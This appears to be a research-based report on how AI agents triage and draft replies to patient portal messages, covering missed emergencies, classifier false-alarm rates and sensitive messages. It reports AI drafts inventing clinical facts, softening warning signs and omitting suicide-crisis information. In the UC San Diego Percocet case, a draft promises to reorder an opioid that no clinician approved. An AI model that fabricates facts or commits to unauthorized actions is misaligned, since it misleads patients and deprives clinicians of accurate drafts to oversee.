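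The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, each about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the tool's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The tool seems to have recognized emergencies with a well-known set of symptoms and struggled when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. In its explanation of one asthma case, it named a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

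Adding measurements raised accuracy over the whole test from 55% to 78% but did not reduce under-triage of emergencies. The under-triage rate for emergencies was 56% with measurements and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred in the version with laboratory results, where values that were only mildly abnormal may have made the case look stable.

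According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people normally use the tool. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the original vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing one element of the format at a time. On the same four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might put them, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

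In every free-text error, the scorers had placed the advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. But much of that advice told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test came back high or breathing got worse. The four-step scale has no category for such advice. A clinician who checked two of these answers judged them appropriate and safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

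The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a language model misses emergencies, and a worse one for an inbox agent. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, so their reply does not rule out a high miss rate for that product. They also collected a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate whether the format changed the advice or only how it was scored. In every format, most responses to the asthma case without measurements fell short of the reference answer, so either the models or the answer key consistently misjudged that case.

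Newer models still miss serious cases elsewhere. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each chatbot, the number under-triaged was 4 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The samples are small, but the differences suggest that a hospital's choice of model affects how often serious cases are missed.

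### Why urgency gets lost

One reason an agent can miss something urgent is that its prompt leaves out relevant parts of the patient's record. At Ohio State, the prompt for a general message contained the patient's name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments, but no medication list or clinic notes. If a patient described a new symptom, the prompt might not include the drug that could have caused it. Lee and colleagues attribute these omissions to privacy policy, the cost of each token and time limits in the software.

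A fuller chart helps, but only to a limited extent. With the plain instruction, the Dartmouth models almost never asked about symptoms, even though they received a list of active problems, current medications and up to ten recent encounters. A chart also won't include an operation that another hospital never reported, so someone has to ask the woman with the swollen calf about hers.

Asking the patient a question takes at least one more exchange, but a draft is a single reply. A nurse on the phone can ask about recent surgery, hear the answer and move on to chest pain within a minute. Most tests stop after the model's first answer, so it is hard to know what would have come next. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let the models answer freely, 37% of answers contained a direct question to the patient, and 60% made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. They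 argue that a proper test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers before scoring its advice.

A patient can answer such a question at once in a chat, but in a portal she might not see it until that evening, and her answer then joins the same inbox as everything else. Messages at Emory stay open for days on average, so a written question is safe only if the problem can wait for the reply. If it can't, the patient needs a phone call, or at least a clear statement of when to seek emergency care without waiting for an answer. Emory's drafts omit that statement by default.

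Instructions about length and tone may add to the problem. Emory tells its model to answer patients' symptom questions very briefly, and a short, kind reply leaves little room for follow-up questions. In the Dartmouth test, 94% of drafts written with the plain instruction expressed some empathy, while 2% asked about symptoms. But concise replies can still include questions. The prompt that raised the share of drafts asking about symptoms to 26% also described good replies as usually concise. The difference was that it listed questions as something a good reply might contain.

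Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried instructing the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone needed to see the patient. With this instruction, two OpenAI models reached 90.0% and 88.3% accuracy, the highest results in the study. Each figure comes from a single run, so the approach is promising but not yet established.

Patients also play down their symptoms or pass on reassurance from someone else. The woman might add that her husband thinks she has pulled a muscle. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that such remarks affected the advice in borderline cases, where two neighboring levels of urgency were both acceptable. The advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a minimizing remark and 3.3% without one. Across both groups, just over half of the shifts were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range,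 so the effect was seldom dangerous in itself. The researchers found no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

Models may differ in how much such details affect their advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 variations of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma variations and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variations, and its advice varied most when the case included a minimizing remark.

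### Urgent messages in a slow queue

The sensitivity of a sorting tool, or classifier, is the share of urgent messages it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-urgent messages it leaves unflagged. Both can look excellent in a test with many emergencies. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (2024) tested ChatGPT on 150 invented messages from kidney patients, a third of them emergencies. ChatGPT correctly labeled 46 of the 50 emergencies in the first run and 49 in the second. It correctly labeled 49 of the 50 non-urgent messages in the first run and 46 in the second.

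Real inboxes contain far fewer emergencies, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose 50 of 10,000 messages are urgent, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 45 of the urgent messages and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950, which gives about 498 false alarms. Of roughly 543 alarms, only 45 are real, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of messages that are urgent,

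share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

When p is very small, false alarms outnumber real ones even if the classifier is good. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% in the example would cut false alarms to about 100, and 31% of alarms would then be real, but the classifier would still miss 5 urgent messages.

This hypothetical classifier is much better than any in the largest recent test on real messages. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the company Waymark, studied 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for low-income people. Three physicians labeled each message without seeing any AI system's assessment of it, and 165 messages (8.2%) contained a hazard. The team tested simple word-based classifiers, a decision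 system already in use, and prompted versions of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone and in combination.

The team decided beforehand that a tool would need at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to sort messages without a physician. No tool met both thresholds. The table applies the tools' results to the 10,000 messages in the example. The specificities in the last two rows are calculated from the reported number of alerts.

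| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent messages missed, of 50 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 90% | 95% | 5 | 498 | 8.3% |
| Best balanced single tool | 59.4% | 59.2% | 20 | 4,060 | 0.7% |
| Best balanced combination | 68.5% | 57.5% | 16 | 4,229 | 0.8% |
| Highest-specificity sequence of tools | 29.7% | 87.4% | 35 | 1,254 | 1.2% |
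| High-sensitivity first screen | 85.5% | 28% | 7 | about 7,140 | 0.6% |
| Clinician review guided by disagreement between tools | 93.9% | 13% | 3 | about 8,680 | 0.5% |

The last two options met the team's other target, which required high sensitivity and sent every flagged message to a clinician, but they did so by flagging most messages. In the study's sample, the first screen raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages and missed 12 hazards. The option with the highest sensitivity raised 878 alerts and missed 5. A clinic using it could delay reading 122 of every 1,000 messages, but the missed hazards would be among those delayed, so many clinics might reasonably decide to read every message promptly.

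The table may understate how well a classifier would perform on an ordinary portal. Basu and colleagues had removed messages that were only about scheduling, bills or refills, which are probably the easiest to recognize as safe. They also counted hazards well beyond medical emergencies, including substance use and unsafe surroundings. A hospital with a narrower definition might get better results, but it would need to test its classifier on its own messages to find out.

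A small share of flagged messages is no evidence that the rest can wait. Emory's model flags 3% of advice requests. If hazards were as common there as in the Medicaid messages, the model could catch at most about 36% of them, even if every flag were correct. This is not an estimate of Emory's miss rate, because its patients and its definition of urgent may be quite different.

How staff use the flags matters as much as how accurate they are. If nurses open flagged messages first and still read the others the same day, a classifier with modest sensitivity can help the patients whose messages it flags, and the rest lose little. But if staff leave messages until Monday because they aren't flagged, the software helps delay every urgent message it misses. In the hypothetical example, the five missed patients would also wait behind 543 flagged messages, most of them false alarms.

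### Wording, language and demographics

Patients with the same illness may get different advice because they describe it differently or belong to a different group. Basu and colleagues compared the Medicaid messages with 41 physician-scripted scenarios. The real messages read at a grade level of 4.6, compared with 5.8 for the scripted ones, and 59% contained colloquial language, compared with 20%. A classifier that does well on scripted messages could do worse on real ones. However, the study can't show that the wording caused the weak results, because the two sets also differed in many other ways, including how many messages described a hazard.

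Informal wording did little harm to accuracy when Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the facts fixed. With patient-style wording and a one-letter answer, the models were right 84.4% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the original text. Missing measurements had a larger effect. When the models answered patient-style messages in free text, they were right in 84.7% of cases with measurements and 72.6% of cases with only symptoms and history. Their errors in cases with measurements mostly overstated the urgency, while their errors in the other cases understated it slightly more often than they overstated it. Patients who own a blood pressure cuff or an oxygen monitor might therefore get safer advice than patients who don't.

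The evidence is too limited to show whether patients are treated equally across race and sex. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from about 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. In the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, the tool under-triaged a Black patient in 4 of 8 responses and a white patient in 1 of 8, but with so few responses, chance could easily explain the gap. Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite earlier research that found effects of race and sex in general-purpose models, so a hospital shouldn't take their result as proof that its own agent is fair.

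None of these tests measured the separate effects of spelling mistakes, hedges such as "it's probably nothing", or writing the same message in another language. Each could plausibly change the advice, and a patient who writes in a second language may do all three at once.

Software that rewrites a patient's message might remove some of these differences, but it can also weaken the signs of urgency. To create their patient-style cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite 60 vignettes without adding or removing any fact. A physician with emergency experience checked the rewrites and found that 8 had changed the urgency or the content, including 4 that softened the warning signs. Vanderbilt's message assistant could carry a similar risk. If it changed "I can't catch my breath" to "some shortness of breath", the patient might accept the new wording, and neither the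 classifier nor the nurse would see the original.

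## What clinical content do drafts make up?

Drafts that miss an emergency usually leave something out, but other drafts add something, such as a test the patient never had or a prescription nobody has agreed to write. Researchers call these additions hallucinations, though many also use that word for other errors. "Fabricated content" is a narrower term for statements with no support in the information available to the agent.

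Suppose a healthy 65-year-old man asks whether he should start taking a daily aspirin to prevent a heart attack. A draft that recommends it gives outdated advice, because US guidelines once favored aspirin for many people like him but now advise against starting it at his age. A draft that says he had a stomach ulcer, when the chart lists the ulcer under his father's history, misreads the chart. Leaving out the risk of bleeding is an omission. None of these errors is a fabrication, but a draft that mentions his reassuring heart scan last spring contains one if neither his message nor the prompt refers to a scan.

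A reviewer can correct the aspirin advice by checking a current guideline and the ulcer by rereading the chart. The scan is harder to correct because nothing in the chart contradicts it. *CuraView* (2026), which describes software for checking clinical documents against patient records, gives the similar example of an invented appendectomy. A checker that finds no evidence of the operation can only flag it as suspicious, since the patient may have had it at another hospital. A fabricated statement can even turn out to be true by chance.

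### Four kinds of fabrication

Fabrications differ in what they are about, and this largely determines whether anyone can check them.

| What the draft makes up | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient | "Your hepatitis B vaccination is complete" | The vaccination record, if it is complete |
| A medical claim | A guideline or testing interval that doesn't exist | A current medical reference |
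| An action | "I've sent your referral" or "I will reorder this medication" | The order list for a finished action, but nothing for a promise |
| Something the clinician has seen, done or thought | "I looked at your photo and I'm not worried" | The clinician's own memory |

The last kind could affect the woman with the swollen calf, who attached a photograph that the agent probably never received. If a nurse sends her a draft with that sentence, she will believe that someone has examined her leg.

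A draft can promise more than the clinician has decided, as one from UC San Diego did. *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication* (Tai-Seale, 2025) presents a one-line message from a patient, called Bob in the paper, asking for a refill of Percocet, a painkiller that combines the opioid oxycodone with acetaminophen. The chart data beside the message listed a 15-day supply for migraine, first filled on May 1, 2023, with no refills. It also listed an opioid agreement, which sets out the conditions under which a clinic will prescribe these drugs.

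The draft correctly stated that Bob had no refills left. It then said, "I will reorder this medication for you," named his pharmacy and added that the tablets would be available once the pharmacy had processed the order. Nothing in the chart data supported this. US law does not allow refills of oxycodone, so each further supply needs a new prescription and a new decision about whether the patient should have it. The draft presented the lack of refills as a clerical matter, when it was a reason for the doctor to reconsider the prescription.

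Tai-Seale lists no sent reply, so there is no sign that the promise reached Bob. If a clinician had sent it, Bob might have waited for tablets that nobody had ordered. A colleague might also have read the message as the doctor's decision and prepared the prescription. A promise is hard to check because it is neither true nor false when the model writes it. It becomes true if the clinician reorders the drug, so a busy clinician may be tempted to sign the order to make the draft correct.

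Tai-Seale also shows a reply to Bob from a newer model, which she doesn't name. It contains no promise to reorder and asks him to book an appointment about his pain. But it expresses understanding of a "concern" Bob never mentioned, and warns him about long-term opioid use although the chart data show a single 15-day prescription. It also suggests his treatment may need to change, another judgement the doctor had not made. A single pair of drafts isn't enough to tell whether newer models make fewer promises.

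Promises may be less common in drafts than in clinicians' own replies. In the Boston study of cancer messages, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the physicians' replies to describe an action the clinician would take. But those messages were all questions about symptoms, and refill requests invite promises much more directly. Physicians' promises are also less likely to be made up, because a physician who writes "I'll order a scan" has usually decided to order one.

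### Why the model fills the gap

Replies to refill requests often contain a sentence like "I will reorder this", because the people who write it are usually about to reorder the drug. A language model picks likely next words, so it can produce the same sentence when nobody has decided to reorder anything. Similarly, when a patient asks whether she has had a vaccine, a typical reply begins with yes or no. Clinicians seldom write "I can't see your vaccination record", because they can open it. The model's training data therefore probably contains few examples of that reply, which is the honest one when the model can't see the record.

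The prompt can make this worse by giving the model the clinician's role. Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, printed the prompt they used with GPT-3.5 at the University of Pennsylvania. They told the model that it was a health care provider whom the patient would consult, asked for concise, compassionate and medically accurate replies, and instructed it to direct patients to "my" office and offer "my" help. The prompt included the message's category and urgency but no chart data, so anything a reply added about the patient's history would have been a guess.

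The same prompt included instructions to the model to ask follow-up questions if it lacked information, so it had an alternative to guessing. Emory's three asterisks, which mark a place for the clinician to fill in, are another alternative. Without such an instruction, a model given a prompt for a complete reply has no good way to show that a fact is missing.

Kaur and colleagues then had 49 clinicians rate ten of the model's replies and ten from doctors. The model's replies averaged 4.05 out of 5 for medical accuracy and the doctors' averaged 3.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters judged whether each reply agreed with medical practice, but they saw only the message and the reply, so a reply with a made-up test result could have scored full marks if the advice based on it was sound.

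Tighter instructions can reduce made-up clinical content in drafts but may also make the drafts less helpful. In the NYU Langone study, physicians judged 38 AI drafts unusable and called 28 of them unhelpful. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* suggests that restrictions meant to limit hallucinations may be part of the reason. A hospital that removes every unsupported statement from its drafts could produce replies that only tell patients to make an appointment.

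Longer drafts probably also contain more unsupported claims, since each extra sentence is another chance to add one. Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, told Dartmouth that colleagues estimate they save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that longer drafts can include incorrect information.

### What the chart can correct

Giving the model more of the patient's chart prevents some fabrications. If the software finds the patient's vaccination record and puts it in the prompt, the model can copy the right answer. This works only if the chart contains the fact, the software finds it, and the model uses it.

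An empty result is ambiguous even when the search works properly. If the software finds no hepatitis B vaccination, the patient may never have had one, or may have had it at a pharmacy that doesn't share its records or before the hospital kept electronic records. A plain "no" would go beyond the evidence almost as much as a "yes", so the correct reply is that this chart doesn't list a vaccination.

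Retrieval can't support a draft's promise about what a clinician will decide, because the chart can't contain a decision the clinician hasn't made. The data shown with Bob's request already included his prescription details. More of his chart might have given the model reasons for caution, but it could not have included his doctor's future decision. A search also can't establish that the doctor has looked at a photograph this morning.

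Evidence on systems that search the chart is encouraging but limited. Hu and colleagues describe a study of RadOnc-GPT, a version of GPT-4 that could draw on local patient records and a radiation oncology database. Nine clinicians and trainees assessed its replies in 58 message exchanges with prostate cancer patients. They rated its replies about as correct as the care team's, but hallucination and lack of context were still among its main limitations. The study used an older model, so newer ones may make better use of the same data.

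Retrieval can also introduce errors by finding the wrong data. Chen and colleagues included a code for data from the wrong patient in their list of errors for portal drafts at Stanford, and another for a wrong name in the greeting. A wrong-patient error could come from the search or from the model, and the person reading the message couldn't tell which.

### How often drafts contain fabrications

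The few published counts for message drafts cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The first two rows of the table come from studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed. The third comes from Futurism, a technology news site, which attributes it to a July study of Epic's tool. The last row, included for comparison, comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which tested advice to clinicians in African primary care.

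| What researchers tested | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (published 2023) | 40 questions about vein disease, written to resemble portal messages | Hallucinations | 1 reported case |
| GPT-3.5 (published 2024) | Replies to 31 dermatology messages | Hallucinations | None |
| Epic's GPT-4 tool (published 2024) | 116 drafts | Hallucinations | 7 (6.0%) |
| Decision support for clinicians | 1,469 outputs | "Fabricated or clinically inaccurate information" | 50 (3.4%) |

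The samples of drafts are too small to give precise rates. A simple 95% confidence interval around 7 in 116 runs from about 3% to 12%. Finding none in 31 drafts is also weak evidence of safety, because a tool that hallucinated in 9% of drafts would still produce 31 drafts without a hallucination about one time in twenty.

Futurism doesn't name the study behind the 6.0%. It may be a study by Yan and colleagues covered in Hu's review, in which five primary care physicians helped refine the instructions for Epic's tool using 116 messages. If so, the figure may describe drafts written before the instructions were refined. Physicians' acceptance of drafts rose significantly after the changes.

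Adding up the last three rows would give 57 hallucinations in 1,616 outputs, or 3.5%. That combined rate is no firmer than the separate figures, because over 90% of the outputs are advice to clinicians and the researchers counted different things. A reviewer who counts every inaccuracy will find more hallucinations in the same drafts than one who counts only invented content.

The African study grouped its 50 cases by what had gone wrong, which shows how much the definition can matter. In 22 of them, the model had misread or misinterpreted information. Fourteen of these involved a misidentified drug or a misread abbreviation, such as "FGC" expanded to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In the other eight, the model had misinterpreted a measurement, such as an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

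The evaluators said a further eight contradicted the clinician's notes. But their example is a statement that the patient had no signs of dehydration, and the notes did not mention hydration at all, so this is a fabrication in the narrow sense. The evaluators gave too little detail to classify the remaining 20. The fabrication rate would be 0.5% if only the eight were fabrications and 1.9% if the remaining 20 were too, both well below the published 3.4%.

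Other papers define hallucination even more broadly. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) counts outdated references and incomplete chains of reasoning as hallucinations. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a model's failure to ask for information it needs. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources, only five of which tested models or ways to reduce hallucinations. It did not pool their results because definitions, models and settings differed too much.

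No one seems to have published a fabrication rate for portal drafts by 2025 or 2026 models. Dartmouth's release on its study, which included recent models, mentions irrelevant or inaccurate medical details in AI drafts but doesn't count invented details separately. The nearest recent figure is from UC Davis, where 11.5% of visit notes had invented content. That figure can't be used as a rate for messages, because the notes are much longer than replies and summarize recorded conversations. Newer models may well fabricate less often, but a hospital would have to check its own drafts to know.

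Stanford has a larger set of real drafts, from October 2024 to January 2025. A physician reviewed 100 of them and found at least one error in 57, but this is not a base rate either, because the team deliberately oversampled drafts that an automated checker had flagged. Flagged drafts made up about half of the sample but only about a fifth of the full set. The 57 also include drafts with errors of any type, and many of those errors were breaches of local workflow.

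The Stanford data suggest which fabrications are more likely to get past clinicians. Clinicians used 132 of the 1,570 drafts that the checker assessed. Data from the wrong patient were 2.4 percentage points less common in the drafts they used than in those they discarded, and wrong names were 2.3 points less common, but incorrect guidelines were 0.9 points more common. Doctors would probably spot a wrong name more readily than a plausible but false medical claim. However, the checker flagged only 36 errors in the drafts that clinicians used, and its labels were often wrong, so the difference for guidelines could easily be due to chance.

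Standard tests may also miss made-up clinical content. Many medical benchmarks score an answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. *When Rubrics Fail* tested this method by inserting medically significant errors into answers, with clinicians reviewing the changes, and reports blind spots. This is probably because a rubric can give credit for the points it lists without penalizing content that doesn't belong. A reply to the man who asked about aspirin could cover every point on the list and still mention a heart scan that never took place.

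### From the draft to the patient

In the best-known case of a fabrication in a message draft, the draft assured a patient that she had received a hepatitis B vaccine, although the tool that wrote it had no access to her vaccination records. Vinay Reddy, a family doctor at UNC Health, described the draft in The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024), according to Futurism's account of the story. The Times also found that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using the tool, which is made by Epic, and that officials at several of those systems did not tell patients about it.

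Futurism's account doesn't establish whether the patient received this assurance or whether she had been given the vaccine, and it reports no injury. The case shows that a real draft contained a fabrication that could have caused harm. The doctor presumably remembered this draft because it was striking, so the case can't show how often such drafts occur.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports an error by a tool that did not draft replies to patients' messages. The software produced false diagnoses for a man in England, and the known consequence was an invitation to a diabetes screening he didn't need. The case shows how staff or software can act on a fabrication after it enters the record.

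A false diagnosis of diabetes leads to an appointment, where a nurse may notice the mistake, but a false assurance about a vaccine removes the reason for an appointment, so the patient may never find out. A patient who wrongly believes she has had the hepatitis B vaccine might refuse it when another clinic offers it. If she later has contact with infected blood, she might not seek preventive treatment, which works best within about a day. If the draft had wrongly told her that she was unvaccinated, she would probably have had some unnecessary injections.

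Some fabrications are close to harmless. A patient who has been at home all month will be puzzled or annoyed to read "I'm glad your holiday went well", but she knows the truth and has no decision to make. The risk is much greater when the invented fact answers the question she asked and she can't check it herself.

The danger of a fabrication depends on what the patient does with it, which a reviewer may not know from the draft alone. Suppose a man on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests, asks whether to change his dose. His latest result hasn't arrived, but the draft describes it as normal and tells him to stay on the same dose. If his blood is already too thin, he could have a serious bleed. The same invented result would matter much less if he only wanted a copy for his files.

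The harm from an unkept promise depends on what the patient is waiting for and for how long. A patient who waits a week for a gym letter that nobody wrote loses a little time, but one with epilepsy who waits a week for tablets that nobody ordered could have a seizure. In both cases, the message gives the patient a reason not to ask again.

A clinician may catch these statements before sending the draft, but in a simulation covered by Medical Economics, most physicians missed serious errors that researchers had planted in drafts.

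### Errors that stay in the record

Once a clinician sends a fabricated statement, it becomes part of the patient's record under that clinician's name. A later doctor who reads "you have had the hepatitis B vaccine" will probably assume that a colleague checked. The patient may also repeat the claim at another clinic, where a nurse could enter it as a past vaccination in a field that other software uses to decide who needs a reminder.

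An AI summary can also repeat an error from an earlier note and present it as confirmed. Lee calls this "laundered history" in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a presentation from a National Academies workshop in April 2026. He was describing AI scribes, which write visit notes from recorded conversations, and he traced how an error could spread from a note to the patient's problem list, then to disease registries and the hospital's analytics. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They agreed to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

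Errors in portal messages probably spread more slowly than errors in visit notes, since sending a message doesn't normally change the medication or problem list. But Epic's patient assistant already draws on earlier communications, and other tools may too. An automated checker that compares new drafts with past replies, as Stanford's does, could also retrieve a faulty reply and treat it as an example of good practice.

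A later draft that repeated the false vaccination claim would no longer contain a fabrication in the strict sense, because the prompt would now include a doctor's message supporting the claim. An audit comparing this draft with the chart would count the claim as correct. To find the mistake, someone would have to trace the claim back to the first message and notice that no vaccination record supported it.

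## What goes wrong with sensitive messages?

A reply can harm a patient even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a man writes that his wife died on Sunday and asks what to do with her leftover morphine tablets. A draft that correctly explains how to return unused medicine but doesn't mention her death could hurt him badly. It also doesn't address the fact that a newly bereaved man has a lethal drug in the house, which a nurse might want to ask about.

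The worst failure in replying to a sensitive message is missing a sign that someone's life is at risk from suicide or violence. Much more often, a poor reply probably distresses the patient or damages their relationship with the clinic, so that they stop writing or coming in. A reply can also breach confidentiality by revealing private information to someone else who uses the patient's account.

These harms are hard to put on one scale. The adapted AHRQ scale puts distress near the bottom and death at the top, but the severity of a confidentiality breach depends on who reads the message and what that person does. A parent might be annoyed, but a violent partner might attack the patient.

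A message's tone is a poor guide to how much danger the patient is in. *Patient Centeredness in Electronic Communication* coded 373 patient messages and found that 14.2% were negative in tone and 39.9% expressed concern or worry. Most of the patients who wrote those messages were presumably in no danger, and a patient in serious trouble may write politely.

### Two cases from UC San Diego

Tai-Seale published several exchanges from UC San Diego in which patients wrote about mental health. A woman she calls Caroline wrote that her mother had attempted suicide the previous Friday and was under constant watch in a psychiatric unit. Caroline asked whether anyone on the staff had time to speak with her, what treatment her mother should have, how to support her father, and whether she should restart Lexapro, an antidepressant, before her own stress got worse.

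The AI draft opened with sympathy and then made three numbered points: the hospital staff could tell her more about her mother's care, her father might benefit from a support group, and she could contact a mental health professional if she needed more support. Nothing in the draft was false, but it left out her question about Lexapro, which her own doctor was best placed to answer, and it didn't offer the conversation she had asked for.

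The first reply staff sent Caroline was colder than the draft. They began by hoping the message found her well, referred to "your symptoms" and never mentioned her mother. But they also told her that a nurse had tried to phone her, and gave a number to call back. The phone call was closer to what she needed than the draft, even though the draft was better written.

Two days later, another nurse wrote a more personal reply. She explained that the practice couldn't prescribe for Caroline or hold a visit while she was outside California, and suggested an online doctor through her insurer. Caroline's message didn't say where she was, so the nurse must have learned it some other way. This was the first written answer to the question about Lexapro, and Caroline still had to find a doctor herself.

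The second patient, Deborah, described weeks of "severe and debilitating" anxiety and depression. She wrote that she panicked about losing her job and developed "bad thoughts". Her therapist had suggested medication, and she wanted her doctor's opinion. "Bad thoughts" could mean fears about work or thoughts of suicide, and the only way to find out is to ask her.

Tai-Seale lists no original AI draft for Deborah, but shows three staff replies and a draft from a more recent, unnamed model. Deborah had just discussed her concerns with her therapist, who had suggested medication. The newer model's draft thanked her for talking to her therapist, said that medication and therapy can both help, and recommended that she discuss her concerns with her therapist.

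| Reply | Asked about suicide? | Crisis contact | Answer about medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline: AI draft | No | None | None |
| Caroline: triage team | No | 911 or the emergency room, for severe symptoms | None |
| Caroline: nurse, two days later | No | 988, the national crisis line | The practice couldn't prescribe while she was out of state |
| Deborah: medical assistant | No | None | None, but recommended a visit |
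| Deborah: nurse | Yes | Hotline and website | Would ask the doctor |
| Deborah: nurse, after asking the doctor | No | None | The doctor favored an antidepressant, with two suggestions |
| Deborah: later model's draft | No | None | Talk to the therapist |

Only one of the seven replies, written by a nurse, asked about suicide. But the humans were not reliably better than the AI. The medical assistant wrote to Deborah mostly about check-in times, photo ID and the copay, and told her not to use the portal for symptoms or urgent matters. She came to the clinic two weeks later. If Deborah had received only that first message, she would have been no safer than with the AI draft.

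Tai-Seale concludes that recent versions of the drafts seem more valuable to clinicians for mental health messages, and Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Physician-Patient Communication* (2025), a summary of her talk, repeats this. The later draft for Deborah may well have been a more useful starting point, but it is weak evidence of safety because it missed the most important question. The cases also can't show whether newer models are better, because neither patient's message appears with both an old draft and a new one. Tai-Seale notes that the sample was not designed to be representative, so the table can't be used to estimate an error rate for either software or staff.

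### Abuse and anger

In another exchange, a woman objected to a summary that said she had been fired from a job. She wrote that her husband's suicide had ended 20 years of poisoning and strangling, and that she needed support that recognized her strengths. GPT-4's draft acknowledged that she had overcome many challenges and offered an appointment, but did not address the abuse or her complaint about the summary. The clinic's reply also suggested a visit, but warned that she could lose access to the portal if she misused it. The AI draft was incomplete, but clearly better than the clinic's reply.

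Tai-Seale also describes a model that was told to rewrite the woman's message to sound less angry. The new version mentioned "health issues and a difficult marriage" but left out the suicide, the poisoning and the strangling. A nurse who saw only this version would have little reason to ask whether anyone had hurt the woman.

*Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues, 2024) focused on hostile messages, though it used GPT-3.5 and is now mainly of historical interest. The team drew a random sample of 50 messages that patients had sent to UC San Diego physicians in 2020 and that a program had scored as negative. The team pasted each message into the model, first with no instructions and then with a one-sentence prompt to reply concisely as the patient's physician. Two of the researchers compared the drafts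 with what the care team had written or done.

The drafts averaged 119 words and the staff replies 42. Without the prompt, the model often didn't write as the clinician. One patient told a doctor that he hoped she would spend eternity in hell, and the model drafted a reply explaining that an AI can't go to heaven or hell. The care team arranged a visit. In several other cases, too, staff phoned or booked an appointment instead of writing back. A drafting tool offers only text, so it may steer a clinician toward writing when a call would be better, unless a filter withholds the draft.

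Some drafts could have made a quarrel worse. A patient wrote that his doctor had refused to refill his bupropion, an antidepressant, and that he planned to complain to every medical board he could find. One draft described how to complain to the doctor's supervisor or the state board, and the draft written with the prompt still encouraged him to file a complaint. Baxter and colleagues count this as escalation, though the information may be useful to the patient and he has a right to it. The more serious fault is that neither draft did anything about the missing drug, while the clinic opened a refill request the same day.

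The prompt fixed many problems with tone but created at least one safety problem. A man with 23 years of severe pain wrote that it was a miracle he hadn't killed himself, and that when he asked himself whether he could bear one more day, the answer was always no. Without the prompt, the draft was long and generic but gave the number of a suicide lifeline. With it, the draft was more polished, praised his strength and urged him to book an appointment as soon as possible, but it no longer mentioned suicide or the lifeline, the one detail that might have protected him that night. Both drafts were poor, and so was his clinician's actual reply, which disputed that he was terminally ill and encouraged him to see the glass as half full.

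Baxter and colleagues describe escalation in a few cases but give no count. There was also no agreed right answer to measure the drafts against. In *Insecure messaging*, researchers asked clinicians to answer several invented messages, and the replies varied most for one from a patient angry about his pain care. Clinicians were split between phoning him and writing. One nurse practitioner would have phoned because it seemed easier, and a nurse would have written for the same reason.

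### Warmth and safety in newer systems

No published study seems to have scored the safety of a current inbox agent's draft replies to messages about suicide, abuse, bereavement and serious test results. Guo and colleagues counted 35 studies of AI drafts published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Research on suicide has looked more at chatbots that people use directly. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, for example, studied a mental health chatbot.

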